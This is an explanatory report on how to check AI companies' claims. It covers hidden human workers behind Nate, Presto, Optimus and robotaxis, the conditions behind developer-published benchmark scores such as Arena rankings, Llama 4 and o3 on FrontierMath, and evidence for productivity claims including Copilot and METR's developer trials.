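Nate was a New York start-up whose app promised to buy things from any online shop with a single tap. In April 2025 the SEC sued its founder, Albert Saniger, and federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, so the government's account of what happened inside Nate is an allegation.

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an employee of a prospective investor emailed Saniger in February 2020 to ask how often the app failed and a person had to step in. Saniger replied that the success rate ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% for Nate's target customers and the sites they used most. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time.

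The investor had asked a good question, about the present and about a specific human step. Saniger instead answered about "the automation piece only", set aside problems such as failed credit cards, and assumed a user base that "fairly represents the entire world". It would have been much harder to answer with a hypothetical if the investor had then asked how many orders Nate received the previous week and how many of those a worker had touched. The investor put in $4 million that April and another $5.4 million in 2021.

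Nate raised about $34 million in that second round, which closed in June 2021. On 11 June, according to the SEC, an employee working on automation messaged Saniger to confirm that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The message came sixteen months after the email, so it doesn't directly establish the rate in 2020. But it would be strange for the rate to fall from 93% to almost nothing while Nate was developing its technology, and the SEC also alleges that Nate's engineering leads had told Saniger at various times that they had no working AI.

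*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarises the parallel indictment. Prosecutors put Nate's automation rate at "effectively zero percent" and allege that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases. They also allege that Saniger told employees to keep the rate secret, restricted access to an "automation rate dashboard", and explained the secrecy by calling the data a trade secret. If the dashboard existed, Nate was already measuring what the investor had asked about, so even a refusal to show it to an investor would have been informative.

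The investor's employee tried the app before the investment, and the purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations to ensure that test purchases succeeded. It also alleges that he gave the engineers a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses, so that workers could promptly complete any orders those investors placed later. A buyer can't tell from a correct order whether software or a person completed it.

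A natural disaster in the Philippines then caused a backlog of purchases, which PhilSTAR Life dates to October 2021. *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (Combs, 2025) reports that Nate responded by opening another call centre in Romania. The backlog was an accidental test of the automation claim, since disruption at a call centre shouldn't delay orders that software is completing.

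That autumn Nate also began to use bots, simple programs that worked only on the websites they were written for. Saniger had dismissed bots in his pitch to investors because they crashed whenever a shop changed its pages. So by the end of 2021 some of Nate's orders probably were automated, though not by the technology investors thought they were funding. "Automated" and "powered by AI" are separate claims, and someone checking a company needs evidence for each.

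The news site The Information questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, Saniger allegedly responded that Nate used "humans-in-the-loop" only for payment risks, labelling data, training, and completing purchases in certain "edge cases". These are limited roles, and they don't include the one the government says people actually had. Nate failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023.

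As of June 2026, Saniger was free on a $250,000 bond, with pretrial motions due in September and a status conference set for 5 November. The SEC's civil case was moving more slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain. Quinn Emanuel calls the case the first of its kind to head for trial rather than settle, so it may produce the first account tested in court of how such a claim came about.

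### Presto Automation

Presto sold restaurants a voice assistant that took drive-through orders. The evidence is firmer than in Nate's case because the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) contains findings, not just allegations, although Presto settled without admitting or denying them.

Presto told investors that its assistant had "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer and "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The SEC found that both terms counted only interventions by restaurant staff and left out the other people helping with orders, mostly in the Philippines and India. With the first version of Presto's own technology, which it began to install in September 2022, software turned customers' speech into text, and workers abroad read the text and entered every order. A more advanced version, in trials from June 2023, could complete some orders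 alone, but a person still had to enter about 70% of orders until at least December.

The share of orders that need no help from the restaurant's own staff is a sensible figure for a restaurant manager, because it shows whether the staff can keep cooking. But an investor needs to know about the workers abroad, because Presto hired and supervised them. In January 2023, a Presto executive objected that the company was not telling investors that "AI is doing NONE of the work and all orders are processed by humans".

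The 95% was also too high by Presto's own definition. In December 2023 the company disclosed that the average non-intervention rate across restaurants using its own technology was 85%, and that only certain restaurants reached 95%. The figures for its largest customer came from a system belonging to a supplier, Hi Auto. Presto had not independently verified those figures, and its executives knew that human agents supported the system to some extent. The SEC's order doesn't include a true automation rate for Hi Auto's system.

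Presto corrected its claims in stages after it learned of the SEC's investigation. As late as August 2023 it was advertising that its assistant "consistently takes over 95% of the orders without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*. It later changed the wording to refer only to intervention by restaurant staff. In October it disclosed that off-site agents entered and corrected orders, and in November that more than 70% of orders required them. In December Presto explained that the November figure, which readers would naturally have taken to cover the whole business, applied only to the few pilot locations, and that every order required an agent at most of the others.

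Restaurant Dive reported that Presto later announced a version called "Pure AI", which runs without off-site workers and turns to a restaurant employee when it can't complete an order. The company noted that its off-site workers could step in before the AI had finished. If they often did, the 70% overstates how much help the pilot software needed. An intervention rate measures how often people stepped in, and the only way to find out how often they needed to is to run the system without them. The change could also lower Presto's old metric, the non-intervention rate, even as the true automation rate rises, because difficult orders that once went to a worker in Manila now go to someone at the restaurant.

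### Optimus and the "no teleoperation" label

*Teleoperation* is control of a robot or vehicle by a person at a distance. At Tesla's robotaxi event in October 2024, its Optimus humanoid robots served drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that people were apparently teleoperating some of the robots, which Tesla did not advertise. At least one robot told a guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous". People who saw clips of the party online could not find this out by asking, as guests could.

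In December 2025, an Optimus robot handing out water at a Tesla event in Miami knocked over some bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Many viewers thought it looked as if a remote operator had just taken off a virtual-reality headset. The suspicion is reasonable, because Tesla has used such headsets to train its robots, but the gesture is weak evidence of remote operation. A robot trained on recordings of people in headsets might also have learned the gesture. Tesla had not explained the fall when Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote about it.

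Two months earlier, Elon Musk had described a video of Optimus doing martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated". Other makers of humanoid robots now put similar labels on their videos, such as "no teleoperation" or "fully autonomous". The labels are an improvement because they are specific enough to be false. But a robot that can only repeat a rehearsed movement can do so without an operator, so the label is poor evidence of general skill. It also covers only the robot in the video, so Musk's statement about the martial arts isn't evidence of who was controlling the robot in Miami.

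### Robotaxis

Self-driving taxis are harder to judge than Nate or Presto, because software clearly does most of the driving and the remaining human role is mainly rescue. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how remote staff assist their vehicles. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. Five of the other companies gave these accounts:

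| Company | What remote staff do | Whether they can drive |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest paths | No, except for a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, which Waymo had used only in training |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path, nudge it forward or back | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | No |
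| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | No |
| Nuro | Give limited input in unusual situations | No |

All of this is the companies' own description. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that covers all seven companies, says none of them would disclose how often their vehicles receive remote assistance. May Mobility argued that companies have no standard way to count interventions, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo made a better argument in its letter, that a count of requests is not very informative because the car resolves the vast majority of them before anyone answers. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan, and Waymo's argument doesn't justify withholding that figure.

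Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% now. Both figures are shares of all remote interactions, so they don't show whether the cars need help less often. The total would be unchanged if interactions for other reasons rose by as much as those for obstacles fell.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drives over four million miles and gives over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. If the cars average 20 mph, four million miles take 200,000 hours, so remote staff who each handle one car at a time could attend to at most about 6% of the driving. If the figures are right, people are not secretly driving Waymo's fleet remotely.

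But the same figures are also consistent with frequent help. The agents' hours come to about 106 seconds per ride. If agents spent a third of that time answering requests from cars, and each answer took ten seconds, the average ride would involve three or four answers. Outsiders can't tell what the real number is. It may be far lower, and Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen over time.

To a passenger, "driverless" mostly means that no person is steering, and Waymo says this is true of its cars even when people occasionally help them. Tesla says its cars normally drive themselves too, but a trip in which someone takes control remotely has had a driver for part of the way, and Tesla should count such trips separately. Both companies also call their services "fully autonomous", which is a stronger claim because it suggests that the vehicles can operate without any human help.

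One way to test the stronger claim is to imagine that all the remote staff went home. Aurora says that a truck which gets no answer would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. That is a good answer about safety, but the truck would not complete its delivery. Hardly anyone would object to "fully autonomous" if one trip in 10,000 ended this way, but if one in ten did, the service would depend on its staff, and investors and city officials would have good reason to feel misled. The companies have the data to say which rate is closer to the truth.

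Remote advice can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Every company had assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. One incident is weak evidence about crash rates, but in this case a person's answer seems to have determined what the car did. The distinction between advising a car and driving it is less clear than the companies suggest. Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection or an agent without a US licence was to blame, but it has no evidence for either.

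### Finding the people

Customers can test some of these claims themselves, provided the company doesn't know who they are. Someone checking Nate could have opened an account with an unfamiliar email address and timed some purchases. Saniger allegedly told one investor that orders took 10 seconds on average, and a person can hardly fill in a checkout page that fast. Twenty purchases would have been enough, because if only 7% of orders needed a person, the chance of five or more slow ones would be about 1%.

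Software can be slow too, so it helps to repeat the purchases at busy and quiet hours. If people are doing the work, the wait tends to grow when orders pile up or a shift ends. Timing works less well on a service like Presto's, where a conversation at the window already takes a while and a quick typist could go unnoticed.

With cars, by contrast, a slow response from remote agents supports the claim that they aren't driving. Waymo says its agents don't drive, and that their advice takes seconds to arrive, counting both the connection and the agent's thinking time. A car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres every second, so nobody could steer it in traffic with that delay. But the delay is Waymo's own figure, so someone would have to measure it independently.

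Payroll and contractor records are hard to get, but they are also hard for a company to explain away. A worker who needs three minutes per order can handle 160 in an eight-hour shift, so 200 workers could handle 32,000 a day. If a company with 200 contractors receives about that many orders, its AI is probably not doing much. Changes over time are useful evidence even when the time per order is unknown. Contractor hours per order should fall as automation improves, so if contractor hours grow as fast as sales, the company has not automated much more of the work.

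The best evidence is a log of every intervention, showing what the system proposed, what the person did and how long it took. Investors and regulators could calculate any of the rates above from it, whatever the company calls them. The robotaxi companies already keep these records. May Mobility adds each remote proposal to the vehicle's log and records its agents' screens, Tesla logs all remote actions, and Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day.

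## Benchmark scores published by the developer

Anyone with a benchmark's questions and access to the model can rerun the test, whereas only Waymo can count the requests its cars send for help. Benchmark scores should therefore be among the easiest company claims to check, but outsiders often get a different score from the developer's, commonly because they ran a somewhat different test under the same name.

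### How a score is produced

A developer picks a version of its model, writes the prompt around each question, chooses the tools and computing power the model may use, decides how many attempts to count, and grades the answers. Each choice can change the score, and the developer also chooses which competitors' scores to publish beside it.

When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4, using scores that OpenAI had published a year earlier. By then OpenAI was selling an improved version, GPT-4 Turbo. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan found in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Anthropic's figures were accurate, and a footnote mentioned that other researchers had reported higher scores for GPT-4.

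Prompts matter most when scores are close. OpenAI announced that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, compared with 86.8% for Opus. But OpenAI had told GPT-4o to reason step by step, while the other models' scores came from tests without that instruction. Under the same conditions as the other models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, so most of its lead came from the prompt.

A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks drafts. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gave GPT-6 Astra ten problems in October. The model alone solved seven, for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness using the same model, solved nine, for $1,888. A company could advertise either result as its model's performance, though the second cost about fifty times as much.

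A benchmark score means little without the rule for counting attempts. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. It scores 80% with one attempt per problem (pass@1), 99.8% if at least one of four attempts must succeed (pass@4), and 41% if all four must succeed (pass^4). These figures assume independent attempts, but the counting rule still matters when attempts resemble each other.

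Grading rules can also change scores. In April 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers written as "The best answer is A". This raised Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 on the firm's overall index, but the larger Llama 4 Maverick only from 49 to 50, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Scout had given more correct answers than its first score reflected, but the grading software had rejected their format.

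### Testing many variants and publishing one

A developer can test many variants of a model and publish only the best score. If it tests 20 equally good variants and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be, on average, about 19 points above the variants' true level.

| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement in the best score |
|---|---|
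| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 20 | 18.7 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points |

Real variants differ in quality, which makes the practice easier to defend. If their true levels also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer of 20 will score about 26 points above the average variant, and roughly half of that lead will reflect a real difference in quality. Testing many variants is a sensible way to choose a product, but it is a mistake to publish the score used to pick the winner, because a second test of the winner alone would give an unbiased one.

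### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, is a website where people type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. Ignoring ties, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that a few large developers had been testing many unreleased variants on the site at once and could keep the scores they didn't like private. Meta had 27 such variants in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of the year. Many of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the site.

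To measure the noise, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, or a standard deviation of about 10, so 17-point gaps between identical models are common. A developer testing 27 identical variants would on average get a best score about 20 points too high. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that noise alone is less likely to explain.

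The paper's simulations suggest far larger gains, but they are hard to rely on. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In its published reply, Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes come in. Arena's figure is roughly the right size. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of a variant's score is about 6 points, so the best score among 50 identical variants would be about 14 points too high.

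An 11-point lead is a tiny difference in quality, since the higher-rated model wins about 51.6% of contests between the two. But when four models are within 17 points of each other, 11 points can move a model several places in the ranking, and companies advertise their places. Singh and colleagues are mostly concerned with ranks and Arena with ratings, so both have a valid point.

They also disagreed about whether developers had equal access to private testing. Arena said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew about the option. Private tests also give developers users' questions, which they can train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate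 on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that an AI model grades ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how much the training would help with human voters.

### Llama 4

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published on 5 April, reported that Llama 4 Maverick had "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put it second on the leaderboard. Meta released a different version for download, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

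LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder noted that the model's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and many emoticons. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model had been customised to appeal to voters. Meta's announcement accurately called the model "experimental", but few readers would have guessed that the downloadable version would rank thirty places lower.

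Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all sorts of versions, a reply that heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* calls somewhat evasive. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, separately denied a rumour that Meta had trained on benchmark questions, and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting the model up. In January 2026, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's summary of the interview, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving for his own start-up, so he wasn't neutral, but his account matches what LMArena had already shown.

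The 32nd place also needs some caution, because the same leaderboard ranked the older Qwen 2.5 above Anthropic's popular Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that voters reward things other than ability. The two ranks are good evidence that the versions differed, but weaker evidence that the downloadable model was bad.

### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, when most rivals managed about 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that on 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released the model, Epoch published its own result of about 10%.

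OpenAI had partly disclosed the conditions. Dataconomy (2025) notes that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had attributed the higher score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing power on each problem. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

According to BusinessGhana, Epoch thought the gap might come from a stronger harness or more computing power at OpenAI, or from a different set of problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports independent support for this explanation: the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, also found that the released model did much worse than the December preview.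 Because the model, the computing power and the problems all differed, nobody can tell from the two scores how much each contributed.

OpenAI had also commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems, owned them, and could see the solutions. Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published after the o3 announcement, that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about these terms. It was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so o3's 25% score came without that safeguard. Outsiders therefore had to take OpenAI's word that it hadn't trained on the solutions, though none of this is evidence that it had.

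### What changed afterwards

The voting site LMArena tightened its rules in two stages. Under its May 2025 policy, if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena labelled the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, drops the threshold of 10, so the score of any model tested anonymously and then released stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score listed shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.

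New votes correct for lucky scores and the written confirmation addresses the Llama 4 problem, but a developer can still tune the released model itself to please voters. Developers may also still test multiple variants and withdraw them, although Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on hiding scores and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. The 2025 policy included a promise to publish every vote behind the leaderboard, but in the 2026 version Arena says only that it releases "a fraction of the data".

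FrontierMath has changed more than once. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the benchmark. Neither of the o3 scores can be compared with results on the new version. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems.

A newer benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), avoids the problem of leaked solutions by using questions that nobody had solved. Five AI models attempted the same 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and Lean to check the proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announced breakthroughs are "a numerator without a denominator". The low score doesn't conflict with the mathematical results OpenAI has announced, because a company can choose its problems and spend far more than $300 on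 each.

Google DeepMind is trying out tests of proprietary models inside cryptographically secure environments, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. If this works, a tester could keep its questions secret from the developer without the developer handing over the model, and nobody would need to rely on promises like those OpenAI gave about FrontierMath.

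### Looking up a score

Readers of an announcement usually want to know who measured a benchmark score, how they measured it, and whether it can be compared with the scores beside it. The *Evaluation Cards* project has built a public database to answer these questions, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

The database gives each score a path that identifies the test. For example, the path for "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" shows that the score is accuracy on MATH-500, one test in the MATH family, as measured by Artificial Analysis. The database also marks whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, lists missing details of the set-up, and flags cases where two reports of the same score differ by more than 5% or used different settings.

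For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacks at least one of the few basic settings needed to repeat the test. Usually both the limit on answer length and the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) are missing. The missing temperature is less serious than it may seem, since some reasoning models don't let users set one. But for tests of agents, no record included the test plan or the limits on the agent's run, and these can matter a great deal, as ProofCouncil's nine problems show.

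Developers document their tests even less than outsiders do. In 180 cases where both reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the database recorded an average of 16.6% of the basic settings for outsiders' tests and 0.0% for developers'. The database relies on automatic collection, so a setting published in a PDF could still count as missing. That might explain part of the gap, but ordinary readers would then have to search for the information.

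For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, though many of these scores came from independent leaderboards rather than developers. Scores reported only by the developer were rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8%, and most common for agents, at 15.1%, so buyers of AI agents have the least independent evidence.

Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, 94 of 181 groups of scores differed by more than 5%. Among all pairs that more than one party had reported, the share was only 7.2%, so the disagreement can look large or small depending on which comparison is used. The 5% threshold also ignores sampling error. On a test with 200 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so two honest testers could easily get scores five points apart.

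The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Journalists* suggests a three-minute check before repeating a company's score: finding the model, seeing who reported the number, and looking at how well documented and comparable it is. The guide also warns that a blank in the database means nobody reported a result, so it would be wrong to write that the model failed. The advice is also useful to investors and buyers, although the database can't help with a benchmark the company created and never released.

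### From the test to actual use

An accurate, well-documented score measures performance on a test, which may not predict performance at work. This is the question of *fit* from the Stanford policy brief, and two results from autumn 2026 differ on it.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in the journal *Science*, of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Microsoft ran the study, and the cases were simulations.

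The second comparison is more useful to a hospital than the first, because few patients have a disease rare enough for a medical journal, and a generalist would refer many of those who do. Even the emergency cases leave out much of the job, since a simulated patient can't be too confused to answer or leave before a blood test. Because the cases were written up with a known diagnosis, they also provide little evidence of how often the system would order needless tests for people with nothing seriously wrong. The study is strong evidence that MAI-DxO can work out a diagnosis from good information, but a hospital would need a trial with its own patients to learn whether they would do better with it.

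The Remote Labor Index comes closer to real work. Mazeika and colleagues built it from freelance projects that clients had paid for (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). An AI agent attempts each project, and its score is the share of results that judges consider at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, and that its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

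Outsiders built the index, but Anthropic published these scores in its own product announcement. Who judged the work matters more here than on a multiple-choice test, because judges can disagree about whether a client would accept a logo or an animation. The rise since 2025 is so large that lenient judging probably doesn't explain all of it.

The score still doesn't show that Fable 5.2 can replace 41% of freelancers. The test uses fixed briefs, whereas real clients change their minds and forget to mention things. A client who hired the agent for 100 such projects would also get 59 that fall short of the professional standard, with nothing to indicate which ones. Someone would have to find them, and the score doesn't include that person's time.

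### Easy questions, every time

Reliability also matters more at work than on most tests, since a business may send a model the same kind of task thousands of times. Google DeepMind released a benchmark for reliability on 24 November 2026, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into families of four similar questions. A model gets credit for a family under the lenient score if it succeeds at least once in four tries, and under the strict score only if it succeeds every time.

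The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. All five got 100% on the lenient family score, but only 80.5% to 92.4% on the strict one. Ordinary errors would explain most of that drop, because four independent answers, each with a 96% to 98% chance of being right, would all be right 85% to 92% of the time. The best models therefore don't seem to have a consistency problem beyond their ordinary error rate, though the strict score still matters to a user who needs every answer to be right.

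*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first in a test run by Google DeepMind, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A company has little reason to invent a result that favours a competitor, so this ranking deserves more trust than one with Gemini on top. But DeepMind's choice of questions could have accidentally helped OpenAI. At least one of five older models had to get each original question wrong at least once in four attempts, and two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. Newer Gemini and Claude models may share their predecessors' weaknesses, which would make these questions harder for them.

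Because of the same filter, the error rates don't apply to easy questions in general. DeepMind kept only questions that had already caused a mistake, and preferred ones where a mistake would look absurd, so models presumably do better on the easy questions people normally ask. Rojas nevertheless writes that the best model still gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong. That figure is the share of families that GPT-6.2 Astra failed under the strict score, and the model's error rate on single questions is considerably lower.

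## Claims about time saved and work replaced

An employer choosing an AI tool usually cares less about its benchmark scores than about how much work it will save. AI companies offer figures for hours saved, tasks finished faster and jobs done by software. Their announcements often combine four separate claims: that people feel more productive, that they finish tasks faster, that they produce more of value, and that the employer needs fewer of them. A lawyer who drafts contracts in half the time may spend the saved hours on work of little value. A firm whose lawyers do produce more may take on extra clients and keep everyone.

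| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People feel more productive | A survey of users, including those who gave up on the tool |
| People finish tasks faster | Timings of similar tasks with and without the tool, done to the same standard |
| People produce more of value | Output over weeks or months, judged by someone who uses or pays for it |
| The employer needs fewer people | Hours worked by staff and contractors, alongside workload and quality of service |

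All of these claims except those about feelings need a *comparison group*, meaning similar people or tasks without the tool. Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to volunteers in its support team, and they close 20% more cases than they did the year before. If colleagues without the assistant closed 15% more, perhaps because the cases got easier, the assistant explains at most a small part of the gain. It may not explain even that, since people who volunteer for new software may have been improving faster anyway. Choosing at random who gets the tool deals with both problems.

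### Microsoft's Copilot figures

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. Microsoft claimed on its website that 67% of users "say they are more productive" after six weeks, 70% after ten and 75% after longer use. The National Advertising Division (NAD, 2025) examined this and other Copilot claims in a decision of 30 May 2025.

The percentages came from a study of 885 people who used Copilot at work and rated statements about its benefits on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". NAD found that these answers measured perceived productivity and did not fit a claim that sounded objective because it gave exact percentages and time frames. It did not think the word "say" in the claim solved the problem. It also noted that people know Copilot is meant to make them productive, which may bias their answers. It recommended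 that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

Microsoft has a fair argument, because the sentence, read literally, accurately reports a survey. The dispute is over how a business customer would understand it, and NAD uses its own expertise to decide that when it has no reliable evidence of how readers understand an advertisement. But NAD's remedy was mild, and Microsoft could have met it by adding a few words about the survey.

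The rising percentages are a separate problem. The study compared users who had been using Copilot for different lengths of time, so the percentages don't show that individual users came to feel more productive. For example, if 67 of 100 new users feel more productive and 11 of the other 33 stop using Copilot within ten weeks, the share rises to 67 of 89, or about 75%, without anyone changing their mind.

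Microsoft told NAD during the inquiry that it had already removed five other figures in the ordinary course of business and would not use them again:

- Users complete everyday tasks 29% faster.
- They write a first draft 43% faster.
- Copilot saves 420 hours a day.
- 71% of users say it saves them time on mundane tasks.
- The projected return on investment over three years is 112% to 457%.

NAD therefore never reviewed the claims on their merits, and the withdrawal isn't evidence that they were false. Some would have been hard to defend as worded. Saving 420 hours a day, for example, could mean an hour each for 420 people or two and a half minutes each for 10,000.

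Microsoft's claims about what Copilot can do were better supported. NAD found that Microsoft's demonstrations supported the claims that Copilot can summarise documents and draft new text. The advertising left out some limits, such as a 3,000-word maximum for rewriting, and the claims did not link to the support pages that listed them. But Microsoft's records showed few complaints and very few failed or shortened results, so NAD concluded that the limits did not affect how people used the product.

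NAD was less satisfied with the claim that Copilot works "seamlessly across all your data". Business Chat, the chatbot version, could only produce text, which users had to copy into Word or PowerPoint. NAD recommended that Microsoft disclose this clearly. Microsoft said it disagreed with the conclusions about its phrasing and implied claims but would follow the recommendations.

### METR's trials with programmers

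People can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, as a trial from early 2025 shows. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

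The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the newcomers (15% less to 9% more).

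METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably led more to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. One participant never finished any task that had to be done without AI.

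*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, supports this explanation. It estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% for tasks that developers had predicted would go substantially faster with AI. Developers apparently had some sense of where AI would help, even though the first group had badly misjudged how much it helped overall. If so, including the tasks they held back would have raised the average speed-up.

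By November 2026 METR was trying another design, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Everyone had eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of developers choosing which tasks to submit. But nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain from having AI at all.

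Current tools very likely speed programmers up, and the 19% slowdown is badly out of date as a description of them. The size of the speedup is harder to say, because as people come to depend on AI, fewer of them will agree to join a comparison group that works without it.

### The scientists' seven hours

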